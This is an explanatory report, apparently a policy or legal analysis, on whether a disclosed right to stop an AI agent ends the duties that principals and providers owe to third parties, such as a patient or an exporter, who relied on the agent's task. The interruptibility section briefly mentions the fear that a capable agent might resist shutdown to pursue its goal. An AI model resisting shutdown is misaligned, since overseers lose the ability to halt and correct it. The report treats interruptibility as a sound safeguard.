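# Whether Disclosing That an AI Agent Can Be Stopped Ends the Duties Owed to Third Parties Who Relied on Its Task

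## The three parties, the termination clause and the question

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out a task with little human involvement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) distinguishes ordinary chatbots, which produce text on request, from agents, which take actions such as ordering groceries or booking a flight through a web browser. Most users do not run the agent themselves. A company, the provider, supplies and operates it. The principal, who may be a clinic, a shop or a private customer, puts it to work, usually under terms of service that the provider wrote.

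Those terms often allow the provider or the principal to stop the agent at any moment. Other people may meanwhile have made plans around the task, such as a patient waiting for an appointment or a customer waiting for a delivery. They are third parties because the task affects them but they have no part in the agreement between principal and provider. The question is whether an agreed and disclosed right to stop the agent also cancels what the principal and provider owe to a third party who has already acted expecting the task to get done.

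A careless answer can do harm in either direction. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that if principals could keep the bargains that suit them and disown the rest, third parties could never rely on an agent, and principals would lose much of the benefit of having one. They are writing about contracts that agents make, but the same worry seems to apply to an announcement that an agent will finish a task. Yet a principal who must pay for every interruption will hesitate to stop an agent, even when it needs to be stopped.

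### Interruptibility

An AI agent is interruptible if authorised people can stop it at any point in a task. OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023) describes interruptibility as the ability to "turn an agent off", which covers both ending the agent's whole run and blocking one kind of action, for instance by revoking access to financial credentials. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) pairs interruptibility with a procedure for safely resuming the work if the stop proves unwarranted.

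Developers want interruptibility because an agent can malfunction or misread its instructions, and a reliable stop limits the damage when other precautions fail. Many also fear that a capable agent might resist a shutdown, since it cannot reach its goal once it is off, so they prefer to build in the stop from the start. Interruptibility has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists it among ten basic principles for managing the risks of agents, and the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar.

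Stopping an agent can still cause harm. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares it to shutting down a chemical process plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the very release that the operators were trying to prevent. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and is switched off after sending two of the invitations. OpenAI suggests that the agent should have prepared a fallback, such as a script that tells the two invitees that the agent has terminated and the meeting may not take place. The invitees have no contract with anyone about this, so the engineers' own idea of a good stop already includes notice to outsiders, though it doesn't ensure that the meeting happens.

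Interruptibility is also a property of the system, and it does not settle who may stop the agent. Perez treats the technical means of stopping and the authority to stop as separate questions. The people who stop an agent may not be acting under a contract. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 from all users after a US government order.

### The termination clause

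The authority to stop an AI agent often comes from a termination clause, a contract term that lets one side end the work, in this case without having to show fault or give a reason. The law of agency also lets a principal end the relationship with a human representative, such as a broker or sales agent, by revoking the agent's authority. Desai and Riedl count this power among the principal's main means of control.

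US government contracts contain an unusually detailed clause of this kind, known as "termination for convenience". The shortest version is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-1 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price) (Short Form)* (1984). Its two sentences allow the contracting officer, who is in charge of the contract, to end all or part of the contract by written notice when that is in the Government's interest, and leave everything else to the regulation's termination rules.

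For the details one has to go to the longer text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012). The contractor need not have done anything wrong. Once the notice arrives it must stop the work, cancel the related subcontracts and protect any property in which the Government has an interest. If the two sides cannot agree on a sum, the Government pays under these heads:

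- the contract price of whatever the contractor has finished and the Government has accepted;
- the costs of the terminated work so far, including the costs of getting started;
- a fair profit on those costs, unless the contractor was heading for a loss on the whole job, in which case it gets no profit and a reduced payment;
- the reasonable expense of winding up, such as accounting, storage and legal work.

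Leaving aside the expense of winding up, the total cannot exceed the contract price.

In an invented example, a contractor has a fixed-price contract for $100,000 and expects a profit of $10,000. It has spent $40,000 and delivered nothing when the termination notice arrives. The contracting officer allows a 10% profit on those costs, and winding up costs another $3,000, so the contractor receives $47,000. It loses $6,000 of its expected profit because the clause does not cover profit on work the contractor never did. A proposed rule would also cut the time for submitting a settlement proposal from one year to 90 days, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026).

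All of this applies only between the two signatories. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *49.108-1 Subcontractor's rights*, even a subcontractor has no contractual rights against the Government when the main contract ends, and must bring any claim against the firm that hired it. Someone further away, such as a café owner who took a lease next to the planned government office, has no part in the settlement.

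The clause settles accounts between the people who signed it. It does not regulate whether anyone owes the café owner something on other grounds, such as what an official told her before she took the lease. Leaving her out of the settlement therefore does not cancel any claim she may have.

### Two cases

A clinic uses an AI agent to arrange scans. On Monday the agent messages a patient to say it will confirm her scan by Friday. She then gives up a slot she had been holding at another hospital. On Thursday someone with the right to stop the agent does so, and she receives no confirmation by the end of Friday.

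A freight company uses an agent to handle customs paperwork. The agent sends a small exporter a message that it will file his customs papers by Tuesday. The exporter turns down a broker who had offered to do the same job. On Monday someone stops the agent, and nobody files the papers.

In both cases the contract between principal and provider lets either of them stop the agent at any time, so stopping it does not breach that contract. Neither the patient nor the exporter has a contract of their own for the task. If the exporter had paid the freight company to file his papers, the terms of that contract would come first, and much of the question would be one of ordinary contract law.

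Both of them have relied on the task in the sense that matters here, because each gave up an alternative expecting someone to finish it. But a prompt warning might rescue the exporter completely and do very little for the patient, whose reliance is harder to undo. If the exporter hears on Monday that the agent has stopped, he can ring the broker and may still make the Tuesday deadline. The patient's slot has probably gone to somebody else by Thursday.

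### What was disclosed

"We disclosed that the agent might stop" can describe quite different facts. It matters who learned of it, when, and in what words. The table gives four versions for the clinic, with invented wording. The exporter's versions would follow the same pattern.

| Version | Who learns of the right to stop, and when | In what words |
|---|---|---|
| Contract only | The clinic and the provider, when they sign. The patient learns nothing. | "Either party may suspend or end the service at any time, for any reason." |
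| General terms | The patient, months earlier, when she ticks a box to open an account on the clinic's website. | "We may interrupt or withdraw automated services without notice." |
| Specific warning | The patient, in the message that names Friday, before she gives up the other slot. | "An automated assistant is handling your request. We may stop it before Friday, and then nobody will confirm your scan." |
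| Warning plus alternative | The patient, in the same message. | The same warning, and: "If you have heard nothing by Thursday evening, call this number and a member of staff will confirm your slot." |

If the clause was only in the contract, the patient did not know of the risk and could not have taken it into account. Anyone who thinks the clause still binds her needs an argument about the contract itself, for instance that any claim she has comes from the contract and is therefore subject to its limits. The general terms gave her a chance to learn of the risk, but she may not have done so. After the specific warning, she knows the risk when she gives up the other slot, and it is much harder to say that the clinic misled her.

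The alternative gives her a way to avoid the loss, whereas the warning only made her aware that a loss was possible. But it helps only if someone answers the telephone on Thursday evening and can confirm a slot. If nobody answers, she may be worse off than with the warning alone, since she might have kept the other slot if the clinic had not given her a number to call.

### Three duties, and why they can end separately

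People who ask what the clinic owes the patient after the stop may mean any of three things. The duty to complete is the duty to finish the task, which here means confirming the scan by Friday. The duties on stopping are the duties to warn, hand over and leave things safe. Here that would mean calling the patient on Thursday, giving the front desk a list of open requests, and leaving no half-made booking that prevents her from booking elsewhere. The duty to make good is the duty to compensate for or otherwise repair the loss that stopping caused, perhaps by finding her another slot or paying for a scan at a private hospital.

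A duty is discharged when it ends, so that not performing it no longer wrongs anyone. A duty that gives way to something more urgent still exists, so it has not been discharged. One disclosure may discharge some of the three duties but not others.

The duty to complete is the most vulnerable to disclosure. Someone who says "I will do this, but I may stop at any time" has not promised to finish, and a listener who understood the words cannot fairly claim otherwise. But a right to stop the agent does not obviously include a right to abandon the task. The clinic can switch off the software on Thursday and have a receptionist confirm the scan on Friday, and a patient warned only about the agent could assume that this would happen. The specific warning in the table rules out that assumption by adding that nobody will confirm the scan, but the general terms do not.

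The same words do much less to reduce the duties that apply when the clinic stops. From "We may stop", the patient can't know whether the clinic will call her when it does. If anything, a clinic that foresees a stop well enough to warn about it can also foresee that someone will need a call.

The government clause supports treating the duties separately. It explicitly ends the contractor's claim to finish the work and be paid for all of it, yet it also requires written notice, an orderly winding-up and payment for work already done. So even between two parties who both signed, a right to stop at will can exist alongside duties on stopping and a duty to pay, and being entitled to stop does not by itself show that a party owes nothing. A defender of full discharge can fairly reply that the contractor bargained for these protections, while the patient bargained for nothing. A third party's claim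 therefore has to rest on some other ground, such as a promise that the clinic should have expected her to act on, or help that it had begun to give.

A more serious objection to treating the duty to make good as separate is that compensation is normally owed for a wrong. If the clinic had no duty to complete the task, then stopping wronged nobody and there is nothing to repair. But failing to warn may itself be a wrong, and then the loss to repair is whatever a warning would have prevented. For the exporter that could be the entire loss, since a call on Monday would have sent him back to the broker. For the patient it might be close to nothing, because her slot was gone before Thursday. To recover more, she would have to base her claim on the earlier message that led her to give up the slot. Two people who relied on nearly identical messages could therefore have very different claims.

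### Who can owe these duties

Agency law recognises three parties: the principal, the agent and the third party. A human agent can sometimes be personally liable to the third party, but software cannot under present law, because it is not a legal person. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, which describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Desai and Riedl add that agency rests on the consent of both sides and that software cannot consent. Kolt notes that the *Restatement* limits its position to the present and that some legal scholars reject it.

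Some philosophers ask whether the agent itself has duties. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders wrote about the morality of artificial agents in 2004, and the literature on legal personhood for AI goes back to the early 1990s. Even if an AI agent could have duties, someone else would have to carry out most of the duties that arise when it is stopped, because an agent that is off cannot notify anyone.

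That leaves the principal and the provider, and each may be badly placed to act for the other. The provider may be able to stop the agent but not know that the patient exists. The clinic has her telephone number, but if the provider stops the agent, the clinic may not find out until she rings on Friday to ask about her scan.

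## Third-party beneficiaries: rights that come from someone else's contract

The patient and the exporter have no contract for the task, but the principal and the provider have a contract with each other. Courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract between two other people. Traditionally, under the rule of "privity", only the people who made a contract could sue on it, even if they had made it specifically to benefit someone else. American courts began to abandon the rule in the nineteenth century, but in England it lasted until Parliament reformed it in 1999.

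The leading American case is *Lawrence v. Fox*, an 1859 New York Court of Appeals decision reprinted in Open Casebook's *Third Party Beneficiaries*. In November 1857, Holly lent Fox $300 and mentioned that he owed Lawrence the same sum. Fox promised Holly that he would pay Lawrence the next day. He didn't, and Lawrence sued. Fox objected, among other things, that he had no contract with Lawrence. The jury awarded Lawrence $344.66, including interest, and the Court of Appeals upheld the verdict over some dissent. The majority reasoned that Fox owed Lawrence a duty because he had taken Holly's money in return for a promise to pay Lawrence.

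Lawyers call Fox the promisor, because he made the promise the outsider wants to enforce, and Holly the promisee. In the patient's and the exporter's cases, the provider would usually be the promisor, and the clinic or the freight company the promisee.

### Intended and incidental beneficiaries

Among third parties, American courts let only the intended beneficiaries of a contract sue on it, because letting everyone who gains from it sue would go much too far. The café owner who took a lease beside the planned government office would have gained from the building contract, but nobody signed it for her sake, so she is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue.

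The standard definition is in § 302 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American contract law that courts often follow. *An "App" for Third Party Beneficiaries* (Epstein, Cook et al., 2016) quotes it in full. Unless the two parties agree otherwise, an outsider has a right under their contract if two conditions are met. First, giving the outsider that right must be "appropriate to effectuate the intention of the parties". Second, either keeping the promise must pay off a debt that the promisee owes the outsider, as in *Lawrence v. Fox*, or the circumstances must show that the promisee intends the outsider to benefit.

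Epstein and colleagues discuss a roofing case from 2012, *Logan-Baldwin v. L.S.M. General Contractors*, that resembles the exporter's situation. Homeowners hired a general contractor, who hired a subcontractor for the roof. After the roofing work had badly damaged the house, the homeowners sued the subcontractor, although they had no contract with him. The court accepted them as intended beneficiaries, since the subcontractor could hardly have failed to know that the work was for the owners of the house. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), by contrast, a warehouse burned down because the water pressure at the hydrants was too low. The owner could not sue on the water company's contract with the city. (Courts tend to be stricter about government contracts, so the warehouse owner may have faced a harder test than the exporter would.)

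The exporter is like the homeowners if the provider agreed to file customs papers for this freight company's exporters, but more like the warehouse owner if the provider supplied a general-purpose agent that the freight company happened to use for customs. A court's decision is hard to predict. Epstein and colleagues surveyed American cases from 2010 to the start of 2016 and found no majority rule on whose intention counts or what that person must have intended.

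The English test leaves less to inference. Section 1 of the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, lets a third party enforce a term if the contract expressly says he may. He can also enforce a term that purports to benefit him, unless the contract as a whole shows that the parties did not intend him to be able to enforce it. In either case, the contract must identify him by name, class or description. "Patients with an open scan request" would probably be enough to identify the patients, but mentioning only the clinic would not.

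The Act also prevents outsiders from enforcing an employment contract against an employee. If a human clerk at the freight company had handled the exporter's papers, the exporter could not have used the Act to enforce her employment contract against her, but a company that supplies software has no such protection.

### Why commercial contracts exclude outsiders

Many outsiders never reach these tests because the contract denies them any rights. Practitioners' handbooks recommend a clause giving only the signatories rights under the agreement, and courts often enforce it. Epstein and colleagues cite a passenger who tried to sue under an agreement between the cruise line Celebrity and a tour operator. The agreement denied third persons any remedy, and the judge would not infer an intention to benefit passengers from a requirement that the operator carry insurance.

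British construction firms reacted in the same way to the 1999 Act. The law firm CMS reports in *The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* that the industry lobbied to have construction contracts exempted. When that failed, the drafters of several standard forms used the forms to exclude third-party rights.

Providers probably exclude third-party claims where they can, because every outsider with a right under the contract is another possible plaintiff, and the provider may know little about how much that person stands to lose. A provider might charge a freight company a few hundred dollars a month, while a single missed customs deadline could cost an exporter many times as much.

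If such an exclusion holds, the exporter never had a right under the contract for the termination clause to end. The argument from the termination clause matters only if he had one, so from here on this report assumes that the contract identifies him and that both companies meant him to be able to enforce the promise to file his papers.

### The argument for discharge

The best argument that stopping the agent leaves the exporter without a claim has three premises:

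1. The exporter's right to have the papers filed comes from the contract between the provider and the freight company.
2. A right that comes from a contract is subject to the terms of that contract.
3. The terms of this contract allow either company to stop the agent at any time.

The exporter therefore lost no right when someone stopped the agent before it filed his papers, because he was entitled to the filing only if nobody stopped the agent first.

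If this argument works, it works even where the exporter has never heard of the clause.

Lawyers broadly accept that a beneficiary is subject to the contract's terms. Under § 309 of the *Restatement*, a beneficiary loses their right to the extent that the contract stops binding the parties, for instance because a condition was never met. Section 1(4) of the 1999 Act subjects the third party's right to the contract's other relevant terms, and section 3(2) allows the promisor to use contractual defences that would have worked against the promisee. Trans-Lex's *Third party rights*, part of a collection of principles for international trade, takes the same approach. This also seems fair, because the exporter paid nothing for the provider's promise, and it isn't clear why he should get a better promise than the freight company bought.

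An old Wisconsin case, *Krahn v. Goodrich*, involved something close to a termination clause. According to Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, a farmer handed over his farm to a man who agreed to support him for life and pay his debts. If the man paid the debts within ten years, he was also to pay each of the farmer's children a sum. He chose not to continue and returned the farm. The children sued and lost because the court read the promise to pay them as conditional on his choosing to perform. The case is an imperfect precedent because the farmer also agreed to take the farm back.

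However, a beneficiary who is bound by the contract's limits also gets its protections. If the contract requires the provider to alert affected customers whenever it stops the agent, and the companies meant those customers to be able to enforce that requirement, the exporter can enforce it against the provider. Basing the exporter's rights on the contract can therefore support duties that apply when the agent is stopped, even though it weakens the duty to complete the task. The companies can also agree to give the exporter a stronger right than the freight company's own. The *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* (Lord Chancellor's Department, 1999) give the example of a buyer who owes an art dealer money for earlier purchases and wants a painting delivered to somebody else. The buyer can have the dealer agree not to hold those debts against the recipient.

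The right to stop depends on the contract's wording. Page notes that someone who has reserved a power to replace a beneficiary must use it as the contract specifies. Termination clauses presumably work similarly. If this one requires three days' written notice and the provider switches off the agent on Monday without notice, the provider is still bound to file the papers on Tuesday. A power to suspend the agent also may not include a power to abandon the filing. Stopping the agent normally ends only future duties. If the agent misses Tuesday's deadline and the provider ends the service on Wednesday, the exporter already has a claim for the missed deadline.

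The premise about where the right comes from is true of the contractual right, but it does not show that the exporter has no claim of any kind, which is the conclusion people who use the argument often want. Section 7(1) of the Act preserves every right or remedy that an outsider has on other grounds, so the Act cannot be read to exclude those claims. American law also has separate grounds, such as promissory estoppel, which can protect someone who relied on a promise without any contract. A termination clause can therefore end the exporter's contractual right without ending a claim based on what the agent's message led him to do.

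### A power reserved from the start and a later cancellation

Suppose instead that the contract has no termination clause, and the two companies agree to cancel it after the exporter has turned down the broker. The law protects the exporter much more in this case.

Some American courts used to protect beneficiaries almost completely. *Olson v. Etheridge* (Bilandic, 1997), an Illinois Supreme Court opinion, begins with the rule of an 1884 case, *Bay v. Williams*, that a beneficiary's rights became fixed immediately and no later agreement could remove them. In *Olson*, the buyers of a business owed its sellers annual payments. One buyer, Engelhaupt, agreed to pay half of what another buyer, Etheridge, owed the sellers. Engelhaupt later settled with Etheridge and Etheridge's bank, which released him, and the sellers claimed that he still owed them $76,500.

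The court abandoned the old rule because it restricted the parties' freedom to change their own agreement. According to the summary in Casebriefs' *Olson v. Etheridge*, it adopted § 311 of the *Restatement* instead and sent the case back to settle the remaining facts. Under § 311 the parties can change or cancel the promise until the beneficiary does one of three things:

- materially changes position in justifiable reliance on the promise;
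- sues on the promise;
- agrees to it at the request of one of the parties.

After that they need the beneficiary's consent, unless the contract provides otherwise.

Stephen Karo, a percussionist, lost under this rule. He belonged to the musicians' union in San Diego but had not worked for the orchestra since a single concert in 1969, according to Lexplug's *Karo v. San Diego Symphony Orchestra Ass'n*. He sued as a beneficiary of a 1979 agreement between the orchestra and the union, which they later changed. In *Karo v. San Diego Symphony Orchestra Association* (1985), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his rights had not become fixed before the change.

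The Ninth Circuit dealt with both kinds of limit in *Stanley v. Carr-Gottstein Properties* (2004). The Stanleys had bought a landlocked plot in Anchorage. A developer had agreed that the city could require it to provide access to the plot across the developer's land. The city later decided that requiring this would be unconstitutional, and it and the developer had the agreement cancelled. The cancellation stood because the Stanleys had not changed their position in reliance on the agreement. The judges added that reliance would not have helped them anyway, because the developer had to provide access only if the city asked for it, and the city never did. The decision is unpublished and has little weight as precedent, but it illustrates how reliance can protect a beneficiary against a later change to a promise but doesn't remove a condition that was part of the promise from the start.

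UK Parliament adopted a similar rule in section 2(1). The parties may not cancel the contract by agreement, or vary it so as to reduce the outsider's right, without his consent if any of the following is true:

- he has told the promisor that he accepts the term;
- the promisor knows that he has relied on it;
- he has relied on it, and the promisor could reasonably have been expected to foresee this.

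Section 2(3) allows the parties to include an express term that lets them cancel or vary the contract by agreement without the third party's consent, even if he has relied on it.

A termination clause is different again, because one side can use it without a new agreement. The Lord Chancellor's Department explains that "variation" means a change to the contract by further agreement. It gives the example of a building contract that allows one party to alter the details of the work. Using that power changes the work but not the contract, so section 2(1) does not apply. No official note extends this example to ending the contract, but section 2(1) covers only what the parties do "by agreement", which suggests that it does not apply to using a termination clause either.

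Such reserved powers are ordinary, as life insurance shows. A niece named as beneficiary of her aunt's policy is a textbook example of an outsider with rights under a contract. But according to the textbook chapter *Third-Party Beneficiaries*, standard policies let the policyholder name someone else, borrow against the policy or cash it in. If the niece takes out a mortgage expecting the money, and her aunt then names a nephew instead, the insurer owes the niece nothing under the policy.

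### The exporter's claim, with dates

Suppose the provider and the freight company sign their contract on 2 March 2026. The agent's message reaches the exporter on 12 March, and he turns down the broker on 13 March. Somebody stops the agent on 16 March, and the deadline passes on 17 March. The table shows what remains of the exporter's contractual right to have the papers filed, assuming that he relied on the promise in the contract and that the provider could have foreseen that he would.

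| What the two companies did | Under § 311 of the *Restatement* | Under section 2 of the 1999 Act |
|---|---|---|
| The contract of 2 March lets either stop at any time. The provider does so on 16 March. | No right to the filing | No right to the filing |
| The contract has no such clause. They agree on 16 March to cancel it. | The right survives | The right survives |
| The contract has no such clause. They agree to cancel it on the evening of 12 March and tell nobody. | The right probably survives, because he relied before he heard of the cancellation | The right is probably gone, because he had not yet relied |
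| The contract has no such clause. They add one on 14 March and use it on 16 March. | The right survives | The right survives |
| The contract lets them cancel by agreement without an outsider's consent. They do so on 16 March. | The right is probably gone | The right is gone, under section 2(3) |

A clause that the companies add on 14 March comes too late to affect him, so it matters which version of the contract was in force when he relied on it. Providers of online services often reserve a power to change their terms without the other party's agreement. Section 2(1) covers only changes by agreement, so it might not apply to a clause added under such a power. But a court might find that a power to update the terms does not extend to adding that kind of clause.

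When the exporter's right survives, he can still complain that nobody filed the papers, even though the freight company gave up that complaint when it agreed to cancel. A beneficiary can therefore end up with a right that the promisee no longer has. The exporter's right starts out within the limits of the contract, but once he has relied on it, the two companies can no longer cancel it by agreement.

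All of this assumes that he relied on the promise in the contract, which is doubtful because he relied on a message from an agent and may never have heard of the contract. A court might accept that the promise reached him through the message. If it did not, he would lose the protection of § 311, and the reliance rules in section 2(1) would not help him either, even though he had good reason to give up the broker.

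In both of the first two rows, the exporter received the same message, turned down the same broker and missed the same deadline. His claim differs only because of a sentence he never saw, which two other companies wrote on 2 March in one row and left out in the other. That difference makes sense if the issue is what the provider sold to the freight company, but it is a less convincing way to decide everything that anyone owes him.

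### Limits on using the power

A right to stop "at any time, for any reason" is usually somewhat narrower than it sounds. American contract law requires parties to perform every contract in good faith, and courts have had to decide how far this limits a termination clause. The best-known disputes concern the government's power to terminate for convenience.

In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had promised a contractor its pest-control work at several housing projects, then gave the work to a cheaper supplier it had known about when it signed the contract. The government argued that its termination clause allowed this. The Court of Claims disagreed, reasoning that if the Navy could drop the contractor for any reason, including one it had in mind from the start, it had promised almost nothing. Some of the judges wanted to go further and allow termination only when circumstances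 had changed since the signing.

The Federal Circuit rejected that broader test in *Krygoski Construction Co. v. United States* (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had ended a demolition contract to rebid the enlarged job after finding far more asbestos than it had estimated. The court upheld the termination. It limited *Torncello* to cases where the government never intended to keep its promise. In other cases, the contractor had to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion.

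Both cases involve contractors' claims against the government, not claims by third parties, but their reasoning can still help the exporter indirectly. Under section 3(2) of the Act, the provider can use a defence from the contract against the exporter only if it would also have worked against the freight company. So if the freight company could successfully challenge the termination, the provider cannot use it as a defence against the exporter either. If the provider had already decided on 2 March to retire the agent on 16 March, and sold the service anyway, an American court that applied *Torncello* to a private contract might refuse to let the provider rely on the termination clause. The exporter would have a weaker argument in England, because English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts.

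These limits will seldom help a third party. If the provider stops the agent because the agent has started filing papers with the wrong customs codes, a court is unlikely to find bad faith.

### Hart's example: who holds the right?

The legal argument has a moral counterpart. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a man who, in return for a favour, promises another man to look after that man's elderly mother while her son is away. The mother will benefit if the promise is kept, but Hart thought that only her son had a right to the care, because the promise was made to him. The son can also release the man from his promise.

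This example supports the will theory of rights, on which holding a right means controlling someone else's duty, mainly by being able to insist on it or waive it. The son has that control, so the right is his. If he calls and says "don't bother", the duty ends, and the mother cannot complain that anyone has violated her right to be looked after.

A will theorist can accommodate § 311, under which the companies need the exporter's consent once he has relied. That requirement gives him some of the control that makes somebody a right-holder, so on this view his reliance gives him a right he did not have before. If only the freight company held the right, it could release the provider on 16 March whether or not the exporter had relied, which would seem to give the companies more freedom than the law does.

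The main rival is the interest theory. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. The mother's need for care might qualify. If it does, she has a right of her own, and the son cannot simply waive it for her. The interest theory also accounts better for people who cannot waive anything, such as infants or patients with advanced dementia, whom the will theory seems to leave without rights. Section 2(4) of the Act fits the interest theory rather well. If an outsider is mentally incapable of consenting to a cancellation, a court can dispense with his consent and order compensation for him, which would make little sense if he had no right.

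Critics of the interest theory reply that it gives rights to too many people. The mother's neighbours may sleep better if somebody looks after her, but no one thinks they have a right to it. Raz's requirement that the interest be a sufficient reason for the duty excludes some of these people, but applying it still takes a good deal of judgement. The exporter's case therefore again raises the difficulty of telling intended beneficiaries from incidental ones.

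The choice between the theories matters much more for a later release than for a power that was there from the start. Suppose the man had said to the son, "I'll look after her unless I'm called away for work." Even if the mother has a right of her own under that promise, it is hard to see how it could entitle her to care when he has been called away. An interest theorist could argue that her needs still give him a duty, but that duty would not come from the promise. On either theory, the argument for discharge from the promised performance is strong.

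Nicolas Cornell argued in *Wrongs, Rights, and Third Parties* (2015) that you can wrong someone without violating that person's right, which philosophers often assume is impossible. On his account, rights concern what a person can demand of others beforehand, while being wronged concerns who has a justified complaint afterwards. If the man never turns up and the mother falls while trying to manage alone, she has a complaint against him, even if only her son could have insisted that he come.

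One reply is that if she has a complaint, she must have had some right after all, perhaps a right that he not carelessly let her depend on him. The disagreement may then be partly about what to call a right. Still, on Cornell's view, showing that the exporter had no right to have his papers filed does not by itself show that nobody wronged him.

Whether anyone wronged the exporter depends on what went wrong. In Hart's example, as Cornell uses it, the man breaks his promise to the son, and the mother suffers from the breach. The provider breaks no promise to the freight company when it stops the agent under a clause the company accepted, so the exporter cannot base his complaint on a broken promise. He would need to point to some other fault, most likely that nobody warned him on Monday.

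## Promissory estoppel: relying on a promise known to be revocable

Promissory estoppel suits the exporter's situation better than the law of third-party beneficiaries, because it needs no contract and he relied on a message rather than on the two companies' contract. Suppose that he and the patient both received the specific warning in the same message that named the day, and understood that someone might stop the agent and that nobody would then do the task. (Whether a given notice makes this clear is a separate question.) Can they still bring a claim based on their reliance?

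### What § 90 requires

The American rule is in § 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. Four things have to be true:

- someone made a promise;
- they should reasonably have expected it to make the promisee "or a third person" act, or hold back from acting;
- it had that effect;
- "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise".

Section 90 also lets a court limit the remedy as justice requires. According to Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, some lawyers at first expected § 90 to cover only gifts to relatives and charities, but courts soon applied it to business dealings.

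Metzger and Phillips (1988), in *Promissory Estoppel and Third Parties*, compare this 1981 text with the 1932 original, which protected only the promisee and required "definite and substantial" reliance. The 1981 version does not separately require reliance to be reasonable, but an official comment lists reasonableness among the factors that bear on injustice, along with the formality of the promise and the extent of the reliance. Reasonableness also matters because a court will seldom hold that a promisor should have expected somebody to rely unreasonably.

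The message went to the patient, so if it counts as the clinic's promise, she is the promisee and may not need the words "or a third person" for a claim against the clinic. She does need them for a claim against the provider, which made its promises to the clinic.

Courts have sometimes allowed third parties to recover for relying on a promise made to someone else. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a grocery chain repeatedly assured a Wisconsin baker that he would get a franchise, and he and his wife sold their bakery at a $2,000 loss to raise money for it. Red Owl objected that it had never dealt with Mrs Hoffman, who owned half the bakery. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let her recover because Red Owl had foreseen and requested the sale. Nevada's highest court allowed a similar claim in 1970 but limited such claims to intended beneficiaries. An Illinois appeals court refused one in 1983,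 when it doubted both the underlying agreement and the extent of the reliance. Metzger and Phillips found few decisions on the point, most of which favoured the third party. A Missouri appeals court, in an opinion published by FindLaw, also reads § 90 as protecting third parties if they prove all four elements.

A claim against the provider faces a particular obstacle in *C.R. Fedrick, Inc. v. Sterling-Salem Corp.* (1974). A manufacturer quoted a supplier a price for sewage pumps. The supplier passed on a higher price to Fedrick, a building contractor, who used it in a bid. The Ninth Circuit rejected Fedrick's claim against the manufacturer, which had no reason to expect this particular third party to rely and had never offered the price that Fedrick relied on. The provider can make much the same defence. It promised the clinic a working service, and somewhere between that promise and the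 patient's telephone the promise turned into a scan confirmed by Friday. (Patients who sued the drug company Amgen over a stopped trial lost their estoppel claim because Amgen itself had promised them nothing.)

A provider that stops one agent service may also disappoint thousands of people at once. Metzger and Phillips worried about this problem with unfinished office buildings and closed factories. They considered limiting liability to plaintiffs whom the promisor could identify when it made the promise, but thought this limit rather arbitrary. Even with the limit, the clinic would still be exposed to liability, since it knows exactly which patients have open requests.

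### England and Australia

In England, the patient could not sue on the message alone. The modern English doctrine began with *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947). In 1940 a landlord agreed to halve the rent on a block of London flats, from £2,500 a year to £1,250, because the war had emptied many of them. By 1945 the flats were full again. Mr Justice Denning held that the full rent was payable once they had filled, but added that the landlord could not have claimed the unpaid half for the war years.

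*Combe v Combe* (1951) held that promissory estoppel cannot give someone a claim where she had none before. A husband promised his wife £100 a year when they divorced but never paid. She had not applied to a court for maintenance, and when she sued on the promise, the Court of Appeal rejected her claim. Lawyers therefore call English promissory estoppel a shield and not a sword. The patient could use it to resist a bill for a missed appointment if the clinic had promised not to charge her, but not to demand a scan.

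English law has nevertheless had to deal with promises that the promisor may withdraw. In *Tool Metal v Tungsten Electric* (1955), the House of Lords accepted that a company which had agreed to suspend certain payments owed to it could start claiming them again only after giving reasonable notice, so its power to withdraw came with a duty about how to do it.

Australia lets people use estoppel to make a claim. In *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988), Waltons, a retailer, negotiated to lease a building that the Mahers would put up to its specifications. The Mahers signed their part of the lease and began demolishing the old building. Waltons had begun to doubt the deal and had not signed. It learned of the demolition, kept quiet for weeks, and pulled out when the new building was about 40% complete. The High Court of Australia held Waltons to the lease, and the Mahers received damages.

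If the exporter relied on this case, Justice Brennan's statement of the test would count against him. The claimant must have assumed that the other side was already bound or would not be free to withdraw, and someone who has read and understood "we may stop" can't claim to have assumed that. The Privy Council had reached a similar result in *Attorney-General of Hong Kong v Humphreys Estate* (1987). The Hong Kong government moved civil servants into flats that it expected to acquire under an agreement marked "subject to contract", and the owners withdrew. The government lost because it had known that the owners could withdraw. It had hoped they would not, but they had done nothing to make it believe that they had given up the right.

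*Waltons Stores* is more useful to the exporter on silence. The judges objected largely because Waltons watched the Mahers go on building when one telephone call would have stopped them. Under Justice Brennan's test, a party can escape liability by preventing the harm without doing what the claimant expected, and a timely call can be enough.

### The argument for discharge

Someone who thinks that the warning ended every duty can attack either the promise or the reliance.

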